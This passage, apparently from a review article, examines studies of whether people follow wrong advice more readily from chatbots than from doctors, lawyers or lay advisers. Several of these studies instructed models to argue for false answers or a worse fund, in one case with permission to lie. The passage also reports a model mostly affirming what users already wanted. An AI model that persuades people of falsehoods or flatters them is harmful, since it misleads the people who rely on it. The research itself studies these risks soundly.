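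In ordinary life, people usually know whether they are reading a doctor's answer or a chatbot's. When the answers were correctly labeled, participants trusted the doctors' answers slightly more than the low-accuracy AI answers (4.15 against 3.93), but when the source was hidden, they trusted the doctors' answers slightly less. Both differences are small, but they give little reason to think that people knowingly prefer bad AI advice to a doctor's.

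### Physicians were also influenced by the source

The four physicians who sorted the AI answers knew that an AI had written them. To see whether this mattered, Shekar and colleagues had three of the four rate the doctors' answers too, and asked six other physicians to rate both kinds without knowing the source. Three raters scored each answer for accuracy, for a combined maximum of 9 points.

Physicians who knew the source rated the doctors' answers 8.12 on average and GPT-3's 7.00. Those who didn't know rated them 8.24 and 8.11, not a significant difference. Both groups rated the doctors' answers about the same, so general leniency doesn't explain why the second group rated GPT-3's answers higher.

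This casts doubt on the low-accuracy category. With three raters, a score of 6 points or fewer counts as low accuracy. Given the average and spread of the scores from physicians who didn't know the source, at most about 17% of GPT-3's answers could have scored that low. The original physicians had put 44% in the low-accuracy group. Many of those answers would probably have stayed out of it if the physicians had thought a colleague might have written them.

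Knowing the source may have made the physicians unfair to GPT-3. It may also have made them read more carefully and find real errors that the other group missed. The study doesn't show which explanation is right, because physicians' opinions were its only measure of accuracy. In either case, physicians who didn't know the source also rated GPT-3's answers highly, which makes the public's high ratings of the low-accuracy answers less surprising.

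### No comparison with wrong doctors

The biggest gap in Shekar and colleagues' study is that it has no group of inaccurate answers from doctors. It separates GPT-3's right and wrong answers but not the doctors', so it compares GPT-3's worst answers with ordinary answers from doctors and can't show how people would rate doctors' wrong answers. If people rated those just as highly as GPT-3's, the problem would be that they can't check medical advice, whoever writes it. If they rated them much lower, this would suggest that something about the AI's writing hides its errors.

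The researchers could have sorted the doctors' answers in the same way. When physicians knew the source, their scores for the 150 doctors' answers varied so much that some must have been 5 or lower, which the paper defines as low accuracy. Another paper, *Patient Education in Bariatric Surgery*, classed 17% of experts' answers about weight-loss surgery as incorrect, compared with 5% of chatbots'.

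Shekar and colleagues expect their findings to apply to newer models because those models can still make things up. That is plausible for confident-sounding errors, but the share of bad answers has probably fallen a lot since GPT-3. The remaining errors may also be harder to spot or occur on harder questions, so ratings of GPT-3's mistakes are a poor guide to how people would treat newer models' mistakes.

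Participants in these experiments had nothing at stake. They imagined being the patient, read a single reply and said what they would do. They did not give their own answer before reading the reply, so it is impossible to calculate an adoption rate or tell whether the advice changed anyone's mind.

### Legal advice that nobody checked

People may also prefer a chatbot's advice when researchers haven't singled out its errors. In *Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Seabrooke and colleagues, 2025), 288 people in three experiments read advice on 18 legal problems about traffic, planning and property. The advice came from ChatGPT-4o or from three UK lawyers, each a specialist in one of these areas. In the first two experiments, participants rated from 1 to 9 how confident they would feel acting on the advice.

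When the source was hidden, 50 people rated ChatGPT's advice 7.23 on average and the lawyers' 6.74. A repeat with 78 others found a smaller but still significant difference, 7.08 against 6.82. When another 50 people could see who had written each answer, the averages were 7.42 and 7.30, which were not significantly different. Most of the change came from the lawyers' advice, which people rated higher when they knew a lawyer had written it.

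Participants in the third experiment could partly tell ChatGPT's answers from the lawyers'. Given one of each, they would correctly pick out the lawyer's about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. ChatGPT's answers were shorter on average (124 words against 170) but scored as harder to read. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that people may have mistaken complexity for quality, though they didn't test this.

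They also didn't check whether the advice was correct, because they considered that unimportant for their purpose. Some of it probably wasn't. In one case, ChatGPT and the lawyer gave accounts of an offence that can't both be right. Someone's father had received a ticket under "Section 5(1)(a) of the Road Traffic Offenses law". ChatGPT accepted this name and said that the section forbids unnecessary obstruction of the road. The lawyer presumed that the ticket referred to section 5 of the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, which is about breaking traffic orders for a particular road.

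The preference for ChatGPT is therefore an average over advice of unknown quality. People may have preferred it because it was better, or despite its errors. They may even have rejected its worst answers but rated the rest highly enough that ChatGPT still came out ahead on average. To find out, someone would have to sort both sets of answers by accuracy and compare the ratings again.

### Ethical advice that was good from both sources

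*Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* has the opposite limitation, because it used advice that people already considered good. Its 20 dilemmas came from "The Ethicist", a New York Times column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Given one of Appiah's replies as an example, GPT-4 wrote its own advice in a similar style. In a pilot study, ethicists, clergy, business students and members of the public found the two advisers about equally useful.

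The main experiment had 642 participants in three groups. People who saw only the dilemmas preferred the human in 72.6% of cases, compared with 53.2% for those who also read both pieces of advice with the authors named and 46.3% for those who read the advice with the authors hidden. Since the groups were made up of different people, the drop doesn't show that anyone changed their mind.

Reading the advice may not explain all of the difference, either. The researchers asked the first group whether they would rather receive advice from a human expert or an AI, but asked the others which piece of advice was more useful. Someone could find GPT-4's advice more useful and still want to talk to a person. The comparison between named and hidden authors avoids this problem because the question was the same. Naming the authors moved about 7% of choices towards the human.

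GPT-4's advice was good, so people may have moved towards it after reading it because they recognised its quality. They may also have been responding to its fluent prose, which bad advice can have too. Only a test with deliberately poor advice could separate these explanations, because people who were judging quality should turn against a poor adviser after reading its advice.

Results from four of the dilemmas weakly suggest that they might. In these, people were less likely to choose the AI after reading its advice than the first group, who chose without seeing it. Appiah had given clear instructions in those cases, while GPT-4 had been more abstract. But readers can notice vague advice more easily than advice that is clear but wrong.

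### What people respond to in the writing

Physicians' and chatbots' answers also differ in ways unrelated to accuracy. Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, showed 1,454 people one medical answer each, written either by ChatGPT or by a physician on Reddit, with its author labelled truthfully or falsely. On a scale from 1 to 5, people trusted ChatGPT's text 0.82 points more than the physicians', whichever label it carried. Labelling a text as a physician's raised trust by less than half as much, 0.36 points, whoever had written it.

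The labelled groups may not be fully comparable, because Ruben and colleagues excluded anyone who misremembered the stated author, and about twice as many people remained in the physician-labelled group. The effect of the wording is still large. Independent coders found ChatGPT's answers better structured, more reassuring and much less rushed. A wrong answer can have all of these qualities, but the study didn't vary accuracy, so it can't show how much they would keep people from rejecting one.

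Few other studies have looked at trust. Richter, Buszello and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, found only ten suitable studies published by March 2025, of which eight measured empathy and two measured trust.

People don't always prefer the chatbot's writing. In *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 20 cancer patients rated replies by GPT-4 and by oncologists without knowing who wrote them. When the replies explained symptoms and test results, the patients found about 78% of GPT-4's and about 78% of the oncologists' at least moderately trustworthy. For treatment decisions, the figures were 51% for GPT-4 and 93% for the oncologists.

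A panel of oncologists rated 97% of GPT-4's treatment replies as fully accurate, compared with 98% of the doctors' replies. Patients distrusted far more of GPT-4's advice than was wrong, so its errors alone don't explain their distrust. They may have distrusted sound advice because GPT-4 had seen only their side of each conversation with the doctor, so its replies could seem out of touch with the discussion.

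## Live conversations in which a chatbot or a person argues for a wrong answer

Someone who doubts a written answer can only accept it or ignore it. In a conversation, they can explain their objection and the adviser can reply. This might expose a wrong answer, because few good arguments support it, or it might let a skilled adviser talk someone out of a correct objection. Several research teams have tested this by telling an adviser to defend a wrong answer in a live text chat. The adviser is either a language model or a person, usually another participant with no special knowledge of the subject.

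### Questions that people tend to get wrong

Many of the 30 questions in Jones and colleagues' experiments have a correct answer that people find hard to believe. Half of them are about physics. In one of these, a person sitting in a canoe in a swimming pool moves a rock from the canoe into the pool, and the question is whether the water level goes up or down. It goes down because the rock pushes aside its own weight in water while it is in the canoe, but only its own volume once it sinks, which is less water because rock is denser. When 90 students tried out the questions, only 19% got this one right.

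An adviser can make a plausible case for either answer to most of these questions, but not all. In one, a sourdough starter doubles in size every day and fills its jar on day ten, so the jar is half full on day nine. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to argue that it was half full on day five, the chatbot abandoned that answer more than half the time.

After answering all the questions alone, each participant discussed five of them with an adviser and answered those again. The adviser had instructions to argue for one of the two options, whether it was right or wrong. In the first experiment, the model also had instructions to build rapport and not to change sides, and it had permission to lie. The adviser argued against the participant's first answer in two of the first four conversations and in the fifth.

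### GPT-5 against other participants

In the fourth experiment, 263 adults in the United States took advice from either GPT-5 or another participant. The human advisers had just answered the same questions. Jones and colleagues randomly assigned them a side, so they argued against their own answer about half the time. After each conversation, the person taking advice saw the correct answer.

Across all 1,319 conversations, participants ended on the adviser's answer 83% of the time with GPT-5 and 65% of the time with a person. These figures include conversations in which the adviser argued for what the participant already believed, so the 263 final conversations are more informative. Participants started those with an average confidence of 90 out of 100, so only about 5% would have switched answers by chance. About 71% of those who talked to GPT-5 switched to its answer, compared with 48%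 of those who talked to a person. Much of GPT-5's lead came from participants who had seen it be right in all four earlier conversations.

The adviser was right in about half of these final conversations. GPT-5 persuaded people 78% of the time when it argued for a true answer and 63% of the time when it argued for a false one. Human advisers succeeded 65% of the time with true answers and 33% with false ones. Discrimination, the difference between the two rates, was 15 percentage points with GPT-5 and 32 with human advisers.

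In this sample, people were half as good at telling right answers from wrong ones when a model was arguing as when a person was, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .271). By a rough calculation, their performance with human advisers could be anywhere from about 40 points better to about 5 points worse than with the model. The evidence is stronger for false answers alone. People adopted these from GPT-5 at a rate 30 points higher than from human advisers, with a margin of error of about 16 points.

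Giving up explains little of why people were so much worse at defending false answers. Human advisers conceded in 6.4% of their conversations and GPT-5 in none of its 702, but leaving out the conversations in which people conceded or never argued their side hardly changes the gap between true and false answers.

A better explanation may be that people find it hard to argue for something they think is false. In the final conversations, advisers succeeded 43% of the time when arguing for a wrong answer they had themselves given, but only 26% of the time when they had answered correctly and then had to argue for the wrong option. The groups were small, but the difference suggests that advisers are more convincing when they believe the wrong answer they are defending.

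Many human advisers also knew too little to make a good case, even for the truth. When they were defending the right answer, human advisers made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for GPT-5. One person said that "the helium in the balloon makes it defy gravity". GPT-5 used mathematical arguments in 59% of its conversations, and people used them in 13%.

The choice of questions may also have helped GPT-5, because Jones and colleagues dropped six that their models struggled to defend but did not do the same for the human advisers.

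Nearly everyone who talked to GPT-5 recognised it as an AI, which may have added to its influence. Its longer messages may have too (a median of 237 characters, against 56 for the human advisers). But 53% of the people who talked to a human wrongly thought their adviser was an AI, and those advisers were about as successful as the other humans. This suggests that what GPT-5 wrote mattered more than what people thought it was. The evidence is weak, though, because people formed that belief during the conversation rather than being told at random that their adviser was an AI or a human.

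### Human advisers with a financial incentive

Participants who receive a flat fee have little reason to argue hard, so Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paid human advisers extra when a quiz taker chose the answer they were promoting. The researchers also paid quiz takers for correct answers. The advisers were again ordinary participants. In the first study, 354 people took a ten-question quiz while chatting with a human adviser, 354 while chatting with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 180 alone. The questions covered trivia, illusions and forecasts. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the adviser to argue for the right or the wrong answer.

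People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of the questions right. Accuracy was 12.2 percentage points higher when Claude argued for the right answer and 15.1 points lower when it argued for the wrong one. With human advisers, accuracy was 7.8 points higher when they argued for the right answer and 7.8 points lower when they argued for the wrong one.

Whether people were better off with Claude therefore depended on how often its advice was right. If it were right half the time, they would score about 69%, slightly worse than working alone. If it were right at least 63% of the time, they would do better with Claude than with a human adviser who was right equally often.

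People adopted 46% of Claude's false answers, compared with 35% of the human advisers'. The rate for human advisers is only slightly above the roughly 30% of questions that people got wrong on their own.

The second study used DeepSeek v3, another model from late 2024. It had no human advisers, so Liu and colleagues compared DeepSeek with the human advisers in the first study, using only the trivia and illusion questions. People adopted 35% of DeepSeek's false answers and 28% of the human advisers', a significant difference. They adopted 92% of DeepSeek's true answers and 90% of the human advisers', not a significant difference. Since the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies, differences between the participants may explain part of DeepSeek's advantage.

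DeepSeek's right advice raised accuracy on the second quiz by 8.3 points, and its wrong advice lowered it by 17.5 points, compared with taking the quiz alone. That drop is bigger than the one Claude caused, but the second quiz replaced the forecasts with questions about finance and conspiracy theories, so the figures don't show that DeepSeek was better at misleading people.

Both models became less persuasive during the quiz, while the human advisers stayed about as persuasive as they were at the start. Claude's adoption rate was about 13 points above the human advisers' on the first question, but its lead shrank by about a point per question, to roughly 4 points by the tenth. DeepSeek started about 7 points ahead and lost its entire lead.

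This decline occurred mainly when the models argued for wrong answers. The rate at which people adopted Claude's wrong answers fell by 1.6 points per question, while the rate for its right answers did not fall significantly. People seem to have become somewhat better at rejecting Claude's errors, so a single conversation may exaggerate how much more misleading a chatbot is than a person.

Liu and colleagues think people learned from catching the models' errors. After someone had remained at least 80% confident in a correct answer while Claude argued against it, their later adoption rate fell from 73% to 60%. Part of this fall may reflect the general decline over the quiz, because these questions came later. With human advisers, catching an error made no significant difference.

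The human advisers also averaged only 14 words per question, compared with 70 for Claude and 51 for DeepSeek. Fourteen words leave little room for an argument, so the bonus may not have produced the strong competition the researchers wanted.

The models' confident tone may also have helped. Claude used words such as "absolutely" and "completely" more often than people did, and advisers who used them more tended to be more persuasive. But DeepSeek used them even more often than Claude and had a smaller advantage over people, so tone can't be the whole explanation.

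### Talking people into the worse of two funds

Little depends on the answer to a quiz question. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) instead tested a choice between two investment funds, one of which was always worse. The experiment took place online and used GPT-5 mini, a smaller version of GPT-5.

Participants had 100 units of experimental money in each of six periods and decided how much of it to invest. They then chose one of two providers whose funds followed the same made-up stock index. Provider A charged 2 units for each purchase and took 9% of the final value. Provider B charged 6 units and took 3%. If someone invests x units per period, the providers' fees reduce each contribution to:

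- Provider A: (x − 2) × 0.91
- Provider B: (x − 6) × 0.97

The two funds are otherwise identical, so these amounts grow at the same rate whatever the market does. For someone investing 45 units, A leaves 39.1 and B leaves 37.8, so A is better. For someone investing 100, A leaves 89.2 and B leaves 91.2, so B is better. The two are equal at about 66.7 units. Participants chose x before they saw the exact fees or received advice, so each had one correct choice of provider.

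The researchers randomly assigned each adviser a fund to promote. When they asked GPT-5 mini which fund was better without telling it to promote one, it answered correctly 99% of the time, so its bad advice came from its instructions. The human advisers were other participants, who earned £2.50 if the investor chose the fund they were promoting. Investors knew that the adviser might benefit from their choice, but not which fund would benefit the adviser.

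Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund. When a chatbot promoted the worse fund, 34.4% chose the better one, a fall of 29.3 percentage points. When lay human advisers promoted the worse fund, 48.8% did, a fall of about 15 points. When the advice favored the better fund, 87.2% of investors chose it with the chatbot and 80.1% with lay advisers.

In another version, investors read that the chatbot came from their bank, which might profit from their decision. A participant playing the bank received a bonus if the investor chose the promoted fund. The bank's stake made no detectable difference. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, 35.2% of investors chose the better one, about the same as when nobody stood to gain.

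Doing well without advice gave people surprisingly little protection against wrong advice. Among those who had invested enough for B to be better, 87.7% chose correctly on their own, but fewer than half did when the chatbot argued for A. Greubel and colleagues suggest that these investors may have understood the task better than others, but also note that B had the lower management fee. Someone who always picks the lower percentage would choose B without comparing the total costs, and would struggle to defend that choice when a chatbot brought up the purchase charge.

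The chatbot and the human advisers used broadly similar arguments. The chatbot mentioned fees in 91% of conversations and the human advisers in 81%, and both usually made a clear recommendation. Most investors sent only one message, so the chatbot rarely needed to defend its advice at length. GPT-5 mini also scored the conversations for persuasiveness without being told which adviser was human. Differences in these scores accounted for most of the chatbot's lead. Scores from another company's model gave similar results, which is some evidence that GPT-5 mini wasn't just favouring its own style of writing.

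The investors had very little money at stake. With average market returns, choosing the worse fund would have cost someone investing 45 units about 4 pence, and someone investing 100 units about 6 pence. Real savers can lose far more to high fees, and they have time to ask someone else or use a calculator. The experiment is good evidence that a chatbot can sway a quick choice more than a lay adviser can, but weaker evidence about decisions that people take seriously.

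### More influence or poorer detection of errors?

In all three experiments where both a chatbot and lay people gave right and wrong advice, participants discriminated less between the right and wrong advice when it came from the chatbot. The table uses the bank's chatbot from the fund experiment because, as with the human advisers, investors knew that someone might profit from its advice.

| Adviser | Follow right advice | Follow wrong advice | Discrimination |
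|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (Jones and colleagues, final conversations) | 78% | 63% | 15 points |
| Other participants | 65% | 33% | 32 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Liu and colleagues) | 89% | 46% | 43 points |
| Paid participants | 85% | 35% | 50 points |
| GPT-5 mini (Greubel and colleagues) | 90% | 65% | 25 points |
| Paid participants | 80% | 51% | 29 points |

The four-point difference in the fund experiment could easily be due to chance, as could the larger difference in Jones and colleagues' experiment. The seven-point difference between Claude and paid participants is harder to attribute to chance, judging by the published standard errors.

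But people followed most of the paid participants' right advice, which left the chatbots less room to improve on it than on the wrong advice. Paid participants failed to persuade people of the right answer 15% of the time and Claude failed 11% of the time, which is about a quarter less often. For the wrong answer, paid participants failed 65% of the time and Claude 54%, about a sixth less often. Measured by this relative drop in failures, Claude's advantage was greater when it was right. The same is true of GPT-5 mini, but not of GPT-5.

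The safest interpretation is that people follow chatbots more than they follow lay people, whether the advice is right or wrong. It is much less certain that people are worse at spotting a chatbot's errors than a lay person's.

Discrimination scores in the fund and quiz experiments also count people who would have chosen the right answer without advice. Without advice, investors chose the better fund about 27 points more often than the worse one, so a discrimination score of 25 or 29 points is not evidence that investors could tell good arguments from bad.

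### A pretend chatbot that challenged right answers too

An earlier experiment seems to show an even bigger preference for chatbots. Amiot, Charoy and Dinet (2023), in *Whom Do We Trust?*, asked 48 people 20 questions about surviving in the wilderness, each with three possible answers. Half the participants dealt with a chatbot called COCCO and half with Hugo, whose profile said he was a researcher on the team. In fact, an experimenter sent the messages for both, following the same script. When COCCO challenged an answer, participants changed it 64% of the time, compared with 31% for Hugo.

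These figures don't measure how often people adopted wrong advice, because the assistant challenged both right and wrong answers, and some of the changes may have been improvements. It also didn't always suggest an alternative. Sometimes it gave a hint, and sometimes it only asked whether the participant wanted to keep their answer. Even without a hint, people changed half of their answers with COCCO, compared with 13% with Hugo.

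The experiment suggests that people took a chatbot's challenge more seriously than a person's, but it doesn't suggest that they believed more of its errors. Hugo was also not an expert on survival. Amiot and colleagues acknowledge that people in the COCCO group may have thought they were there to test a chatbot and were supposed to follow its advice. The two assistants also behaved slightly differently: COCCO replied in about 2 seconds and Hugo in about 12. Each group had only 24 people, so the exact size of the difference is uncertain.

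### Better ratings but similar donations

A chatbot had no more influence than a person in the donation experiment of *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*. Participants rated GPT-5.5 about 0.9 standard deviations more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, who were other participants. Yet people who talked to the model decided to give an average of £26 of the £97 they might win, compared with £28 for those who talked to a person and £30 for those who received no advice. None of the differences in donations was significant.

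This doesn't necessarily contradict the other experiments, because the researchers didn't tell either adviser to argue for a particular donation, and GPT-5.5 mostly went along with what people already wanted. It affirmed their intentions in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. Both rarely challenged people outright. When they did suggest an amount, the model's average was about £37 and the human advisers' was about £36.

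When asked directly how it would divide the money, the model gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation, however, it adapted to the person it was advising. An adviser that mostly agrees with people has little opportunity to change their decisions, no matter how much they like it.

The donation result therefore doesn't show that people can resist a chatbot that is arguing against them. It also can't show whether they would notice an error, because there was no correct amount to give.

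### What a real expert might add

Almost all the human advisers in these experiments were lay people, so the results don't show that chatbots mislead people more than experts would. An expert could give better reasons, answer objections and avoid obvious blunders. People might also defer to an expert's qualifications, which an anonymous participant doesn't have.

Greubel and colleagues recruited people who reported working as financial advisers. When these professionals promoted the worse fund, 62% of investors chose it, compared with 65% for the two versions of the chatbot combined and 51% for lay advisers. The difference between the professionals and the chatbot was not statistically significant. Only about 100 investors received bad advice from a professional, so the true share misled by the chatbot could plausibly be anywhere from 7 percentage points lower than the share misled by professionals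 to 14 points higher.

Greubel and colleagues cautiously conclude that AI remained more persuasive than professionals. Their evidence comes mainly from good advice, which 89% of investors followed from the chatbot and 82% from a professional, a difference that was only marginally significant. When the advice was bad, investors followed professionals at a rate closer to the chatbot's than to lay advisers'. Investors also showed no sign of being better at spotting bad advice from a professional, since their discrimination between good and bad advice was about 21 points with professionals and 23 with the chatbot.

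This is still an incomplete test of expertise. The researchers relied on what people had said about their jobs, and working in finance doesn't guarantee that someone can solve this puzzle about fees. The procedure was otherwise the same as with lay advisers, so investors apparently didn't know they were talking to a professional. A named adviser with a recognised qualification might have persuaded more of them.

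Expertise could also make a planted error harder to defend, because an expert will usually know that the answer is wrong. Jones and colleagues' human advisers did worst when they argued for a false answer after giving the correct one themselves. A test that asks a physics teacher to lie about the canoe might therefore underestimate how convincing the same teacher would be when honestly mistaken. A fairer test would use questions that experts get wrong and let them argue for the answers they believe.

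Jones and colleagues also cite research in which language models influenced political opinions as effectively as professional political consultants and expert debaters. Those experts were skilled at persuasion, so they were stronger competition than participants typing 14 words. But political opinions often have no agreed right answer, so someone who changes their mind about a policy hasn't necessarily accepted an error.

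## Planted chatbot errors tested without a human adviser

Most headlines about people following wrong advice from chatbots are based on experiments in which a chatbot is the only adviser. Researchers give some people a chatbot that is often wrong, leave others to work alone, and compare their answers. This measures how many errors people catch and how much the errors they miss worsen their answers, but not whether they would have caught more of an expert's errors, because nobody received advice from an expert.

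### A ChatGPT with hidden instructions

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three such experiments with 1,372 people in total. For all three, they preregistered their predictions and planned analyses before collecting the data. Participants answered seven short reasoning puzzles, each with a wrong answer that comes to mind quickly.

The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge gives the classic example of this kind of puzzle. A bat and a ball cost £1.10, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? The tempting answer is 10p, but then the bat would cost £1.10 and the two together £1.20. If the ball costs x pounds, the bat costs x + 1, so:

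x + (x + 1) = 1.10

This gives x = 0.05. The ball costs 5p and the bat £1.05.

Participants could use or ignore a chat window with GPT-4o beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short explanation.

In the first experiment, held in a university laboratory, 238 people could use the chatbot and 121 could not. Those with access consulted it on a little over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its right answers 92.7% of the time and its planted errors 79.8% of the time.

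The 79.8% covers only the puzzles on which people consulted the chatbot. They did so on 52.8% of the puzzles for which it had a planted error ready, so they accepted the error on about 42% of all the puzzles with a planted error.

### Errors that people would have made anyway

Even 42% overstates the chatbot's influence, because the planted error was the answer people tend to give on their own. The group without the chatbot got 54% of the puzzles wrong. Shaw and Nave did not ask people for an answer before they used the chatbot, so someone who thought "10p", asked the chatbot and read "10p" counts as having followed it. They call following a planted error "cognitive surrender", meaning adopting the AI's answer with little scrutiny, but a matching wrong answer doesn't show how much the person scrutinised it.

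Accuracy is a better guide to what the chatbot changed.

| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot set to be right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot set to be wrong | 31.5% |

The planted errors lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points. If the chatbot made no difference on puzzles where people didn't consult it, accuracy must have fallen by about 27 points on the puzzles where they did. People followed about 80 of every 100 planted errors they read. On the same assumption, they would have got only about 27 of those 80 puzzles right without the chatbot, and the other 53 or so wrong anyway.

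The chatbot was wrong about half the time, yet people who had it got 51% of the puzzles right, compared with 46% for people without it. By these figures, the chatbot would have raised scores as long as it was right on more than about 36% of the puzzles. This threshold is low because people did so badly on their own. On a task that people usually get right, wrong advice could turn more right answers into wrong ones.

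The chatbot also made people more confident. Those who had it rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for those without it. Their slightly better results justify only part of this difference, since confidence exceeded accuracy by about 26 points with the chatbot and about 19 without it. People who happened to get more planted errors were not measurably less confident than those who got fewer.

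### Thirty seconds per puzzle, or twenty cents

In the second experiment, 485 people could use the chatbot on every puzzle except one, which Shaw and Nave used to measure how well people did alone. About half the participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. The third experiment had the same design but no timer. Instead, about half of its 450 participants earned 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each right answer, and found out after each puzzle whether they had been right.

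The table covers only puzzles on which people consulted the chatbot.

| | Follow right advice | Follow wrong advice | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 92.7% | 79.8% | 12.9 points |
| Second, no timer | 80.3% | 74.6% | 5.7 points |
| Second, 30 seconds | 67.4% | 72.3% | −4.9 points |
| Third, no payment or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 7.6 points |
| Third, payment and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 34.5 points |

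With the timer running, people followed fewer of the chatbot's right answers but almost as many of its wrong ones. This may be because people in a hurry type the first answer that comes to mind, which matches the planted error but not the right answer. It may also be chance, since the timer's effects on following right and wrong advice did not differ significantly. The timer clearly hurt people's own reasoning. Without the chatbot, accuracy on the puzzle was 47% with unlimited time and 33% with 30 seconds.

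Payment and feedback had the opposite effect. With them, people rejected 42% of the planted errors, up from 20% without them, and followed slightly more of the right answers. Shaw and Nave conclude that people check the chatbot's answers when they have a reason to and can learn from their mistakes.

But payment and feedback also made people much better at the puzzles. On the puzzle without the chatbot, accuracy rose from 42% to 64%. Someone who has worked out that the ball costs 5p will reject 10p whoever suggests it, so some of the improvement in catching errors comes from better arithmetic. Compared with how people did alone, accuracy on the puzzles with planted errors was about 19 points lower in the paid group and about 12 points lower in the unpaid group. The difference between the two drops could be chance, but there is no sign that payment and feedback made the chatbot's errors less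 harmful.

The experiment also can't separate the effect of the money from the effect of the feedback. Feedback alone might have produced the result, because it showed people when the chatbot had misled them.

### Who resisted the chatbot

Trust in AI was the most consistent predictor of following planted errors. In the first experiment, people whose trust was one standard deviation above average had about 3.5 times the odds of following an error they had read, compared with people of average trust. People who scored one standard deviation above average on a two-minute reasoning test had about a quarter of the odds of average scorers. In the second experiment, trust again predicted how often people followed the chatbot, but reasoning scores did not.

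Shaw and Nave measured trust after the puzzles, which makes the link harder to interpret. Accepting the chatbot's answers may have led people to report more trust, since most groups never learned that many of the answers were wrong.

In the second experiment, 170 of the 485 participants used the chatbot once or not at all, so they avoided the planted errors but also missed the good advice. Their accuracy was similar whether the chatbot was set to be right or wrong. They scored no higher on the reasoning test than people who used it more, and without a timer they got about half of the puzzles right.

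### Film details that a chatbot gets wrong

The puzzles always required an answer, but *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026), a preprint from July, always let participants decline to give one. It tested whether people would rather admit ignorance than repeat a chatbot's mistake. In five experiments, 3,132 people were given six questions about small details in films and typed their answers. One question was what colour the team's uniform is in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and another was what vehicle Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway* (a blue Toyota Aygo).

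The chatbot was Step 3.5 Flash, a model that usually got these details wrong. For Monica's vehicle, it suggested two different Fiats and an Alfa Romeo. In the first experiment, participants could query the model live. In the other four, the researchers saved three of its answers to each question, almost all wrong, and showed participants one at random. The model made these errors itself, but they count as planted because the researchers chose to show them again.

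The three best-known results come from different sets of experiments. When the chatbot was available, "I don't know" answers fell from 44% to 3% in the second experiment, accuracy fell from 27% to 9% in the unpaid groups of the last three experiments, and average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100 in the only experiment that measured it. In the experiment that measured confidence, "I don't know" answers fell from 17% to 1%. A news report by Constantin (2026), *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, presents the three best-known results as one finding.

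The pattern was nevertheless the same every time. The table shows the last three experiments, in which some participants could win or lose money.

| | "I don't know", no chatbot | "I don't know", chatbot | Correct, no chatbot | Correct, chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third experiment, no money | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Third experiment, money | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Fourth experiment, no money | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
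| Fourth experiment, money | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Fifth experiment, no money | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Fifth experiment, money | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

In the groups without money, the share of wrong answers rose from 45% to 89%. About 26 points of this rise came from fewer "I don't know" answers and the other 18 from fewer right answers, so the chatbot also misled people who would otherwise have answered correctly. Many of those right answers were probably sensible guesses, such as that a cartoon turtle is green.

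Marcoccia and colleagues did not report an adoption rate, but the chatbot's saved answers allow a rough check. Only two of the 18 would have counted as correct (that the turtle in *Momo* is green and that the football team wears white), so someone who copied every answer would have been right about 11% of the time. People who had the chatbot and no money at stake were right no more often than that.

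Without the chatbot, people's average confidence of 30 was close to their accuracy of 28%. With it, they were right 10% of the time but rated their confidence at 76.

### Ten cents for admitting ignorance

The fall in "I don't know" answers means less when a wrong answer carries no penalty. The researchers also counted blanks and random typing as "I don't know", so some of these answers may have come from people who didn't bother to guess. A suggestion on the screen gave them something to type, whether or not they believed it.

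The groups with money at stake are therefore a better test. They earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and lost nothing by declining, so answering was worthwhile only if they were more than 50% sure. Yet people who had the chatbot declined only 2% to 8% of the time. In the third experiment, they would have lost about 38 cents on average over the six questions, compared with about 7 cents for people without the chatbot.

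People asked for the chatbot's answer somewhat less often when money was at stake. In the third experiment, they asked on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4, and in the fourth, where every question came with a reminder of the payment rule, on 4.5 instead of 5.3. People with the chatbot also got more answers right when money was at stake, though still far fewer than people without it. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that the chatbot would weaken the effect of money on people's willingness to say "I don't know", but none of the three experiments supported this.

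In the fifth experiment, the chatbot's answer appeared automatically beside each question. The results were similar, so the effect does not depend on people choosing to ask the chatbot.

It may not depend on a chatbot either. Nobody saw the same wrong answers attributed to a film critic or even another participant, and almost any suggestion might make people less likely to say "I don't know". An older experiment by researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, comes a little closer to a test. In *Users do not trust recommendations from a large language model more than ...* (2024), 199 people answered three hard general-knowledge questions with advice either written by ChatGPT or taken from the excerpts that Google displays above its search results. Both versions contained the same planted errors. Participants could answer each question, winning or losing 5 cents, or decline to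 answer.

People relied on the two kinds of text about equally, which suggests that ChatGPT's writing had no extra influence on them. But each group had only about 100 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points. It also described both sources as an "AI-assistant" and had no human adviser.

### Complaining about the advice and moving towards it

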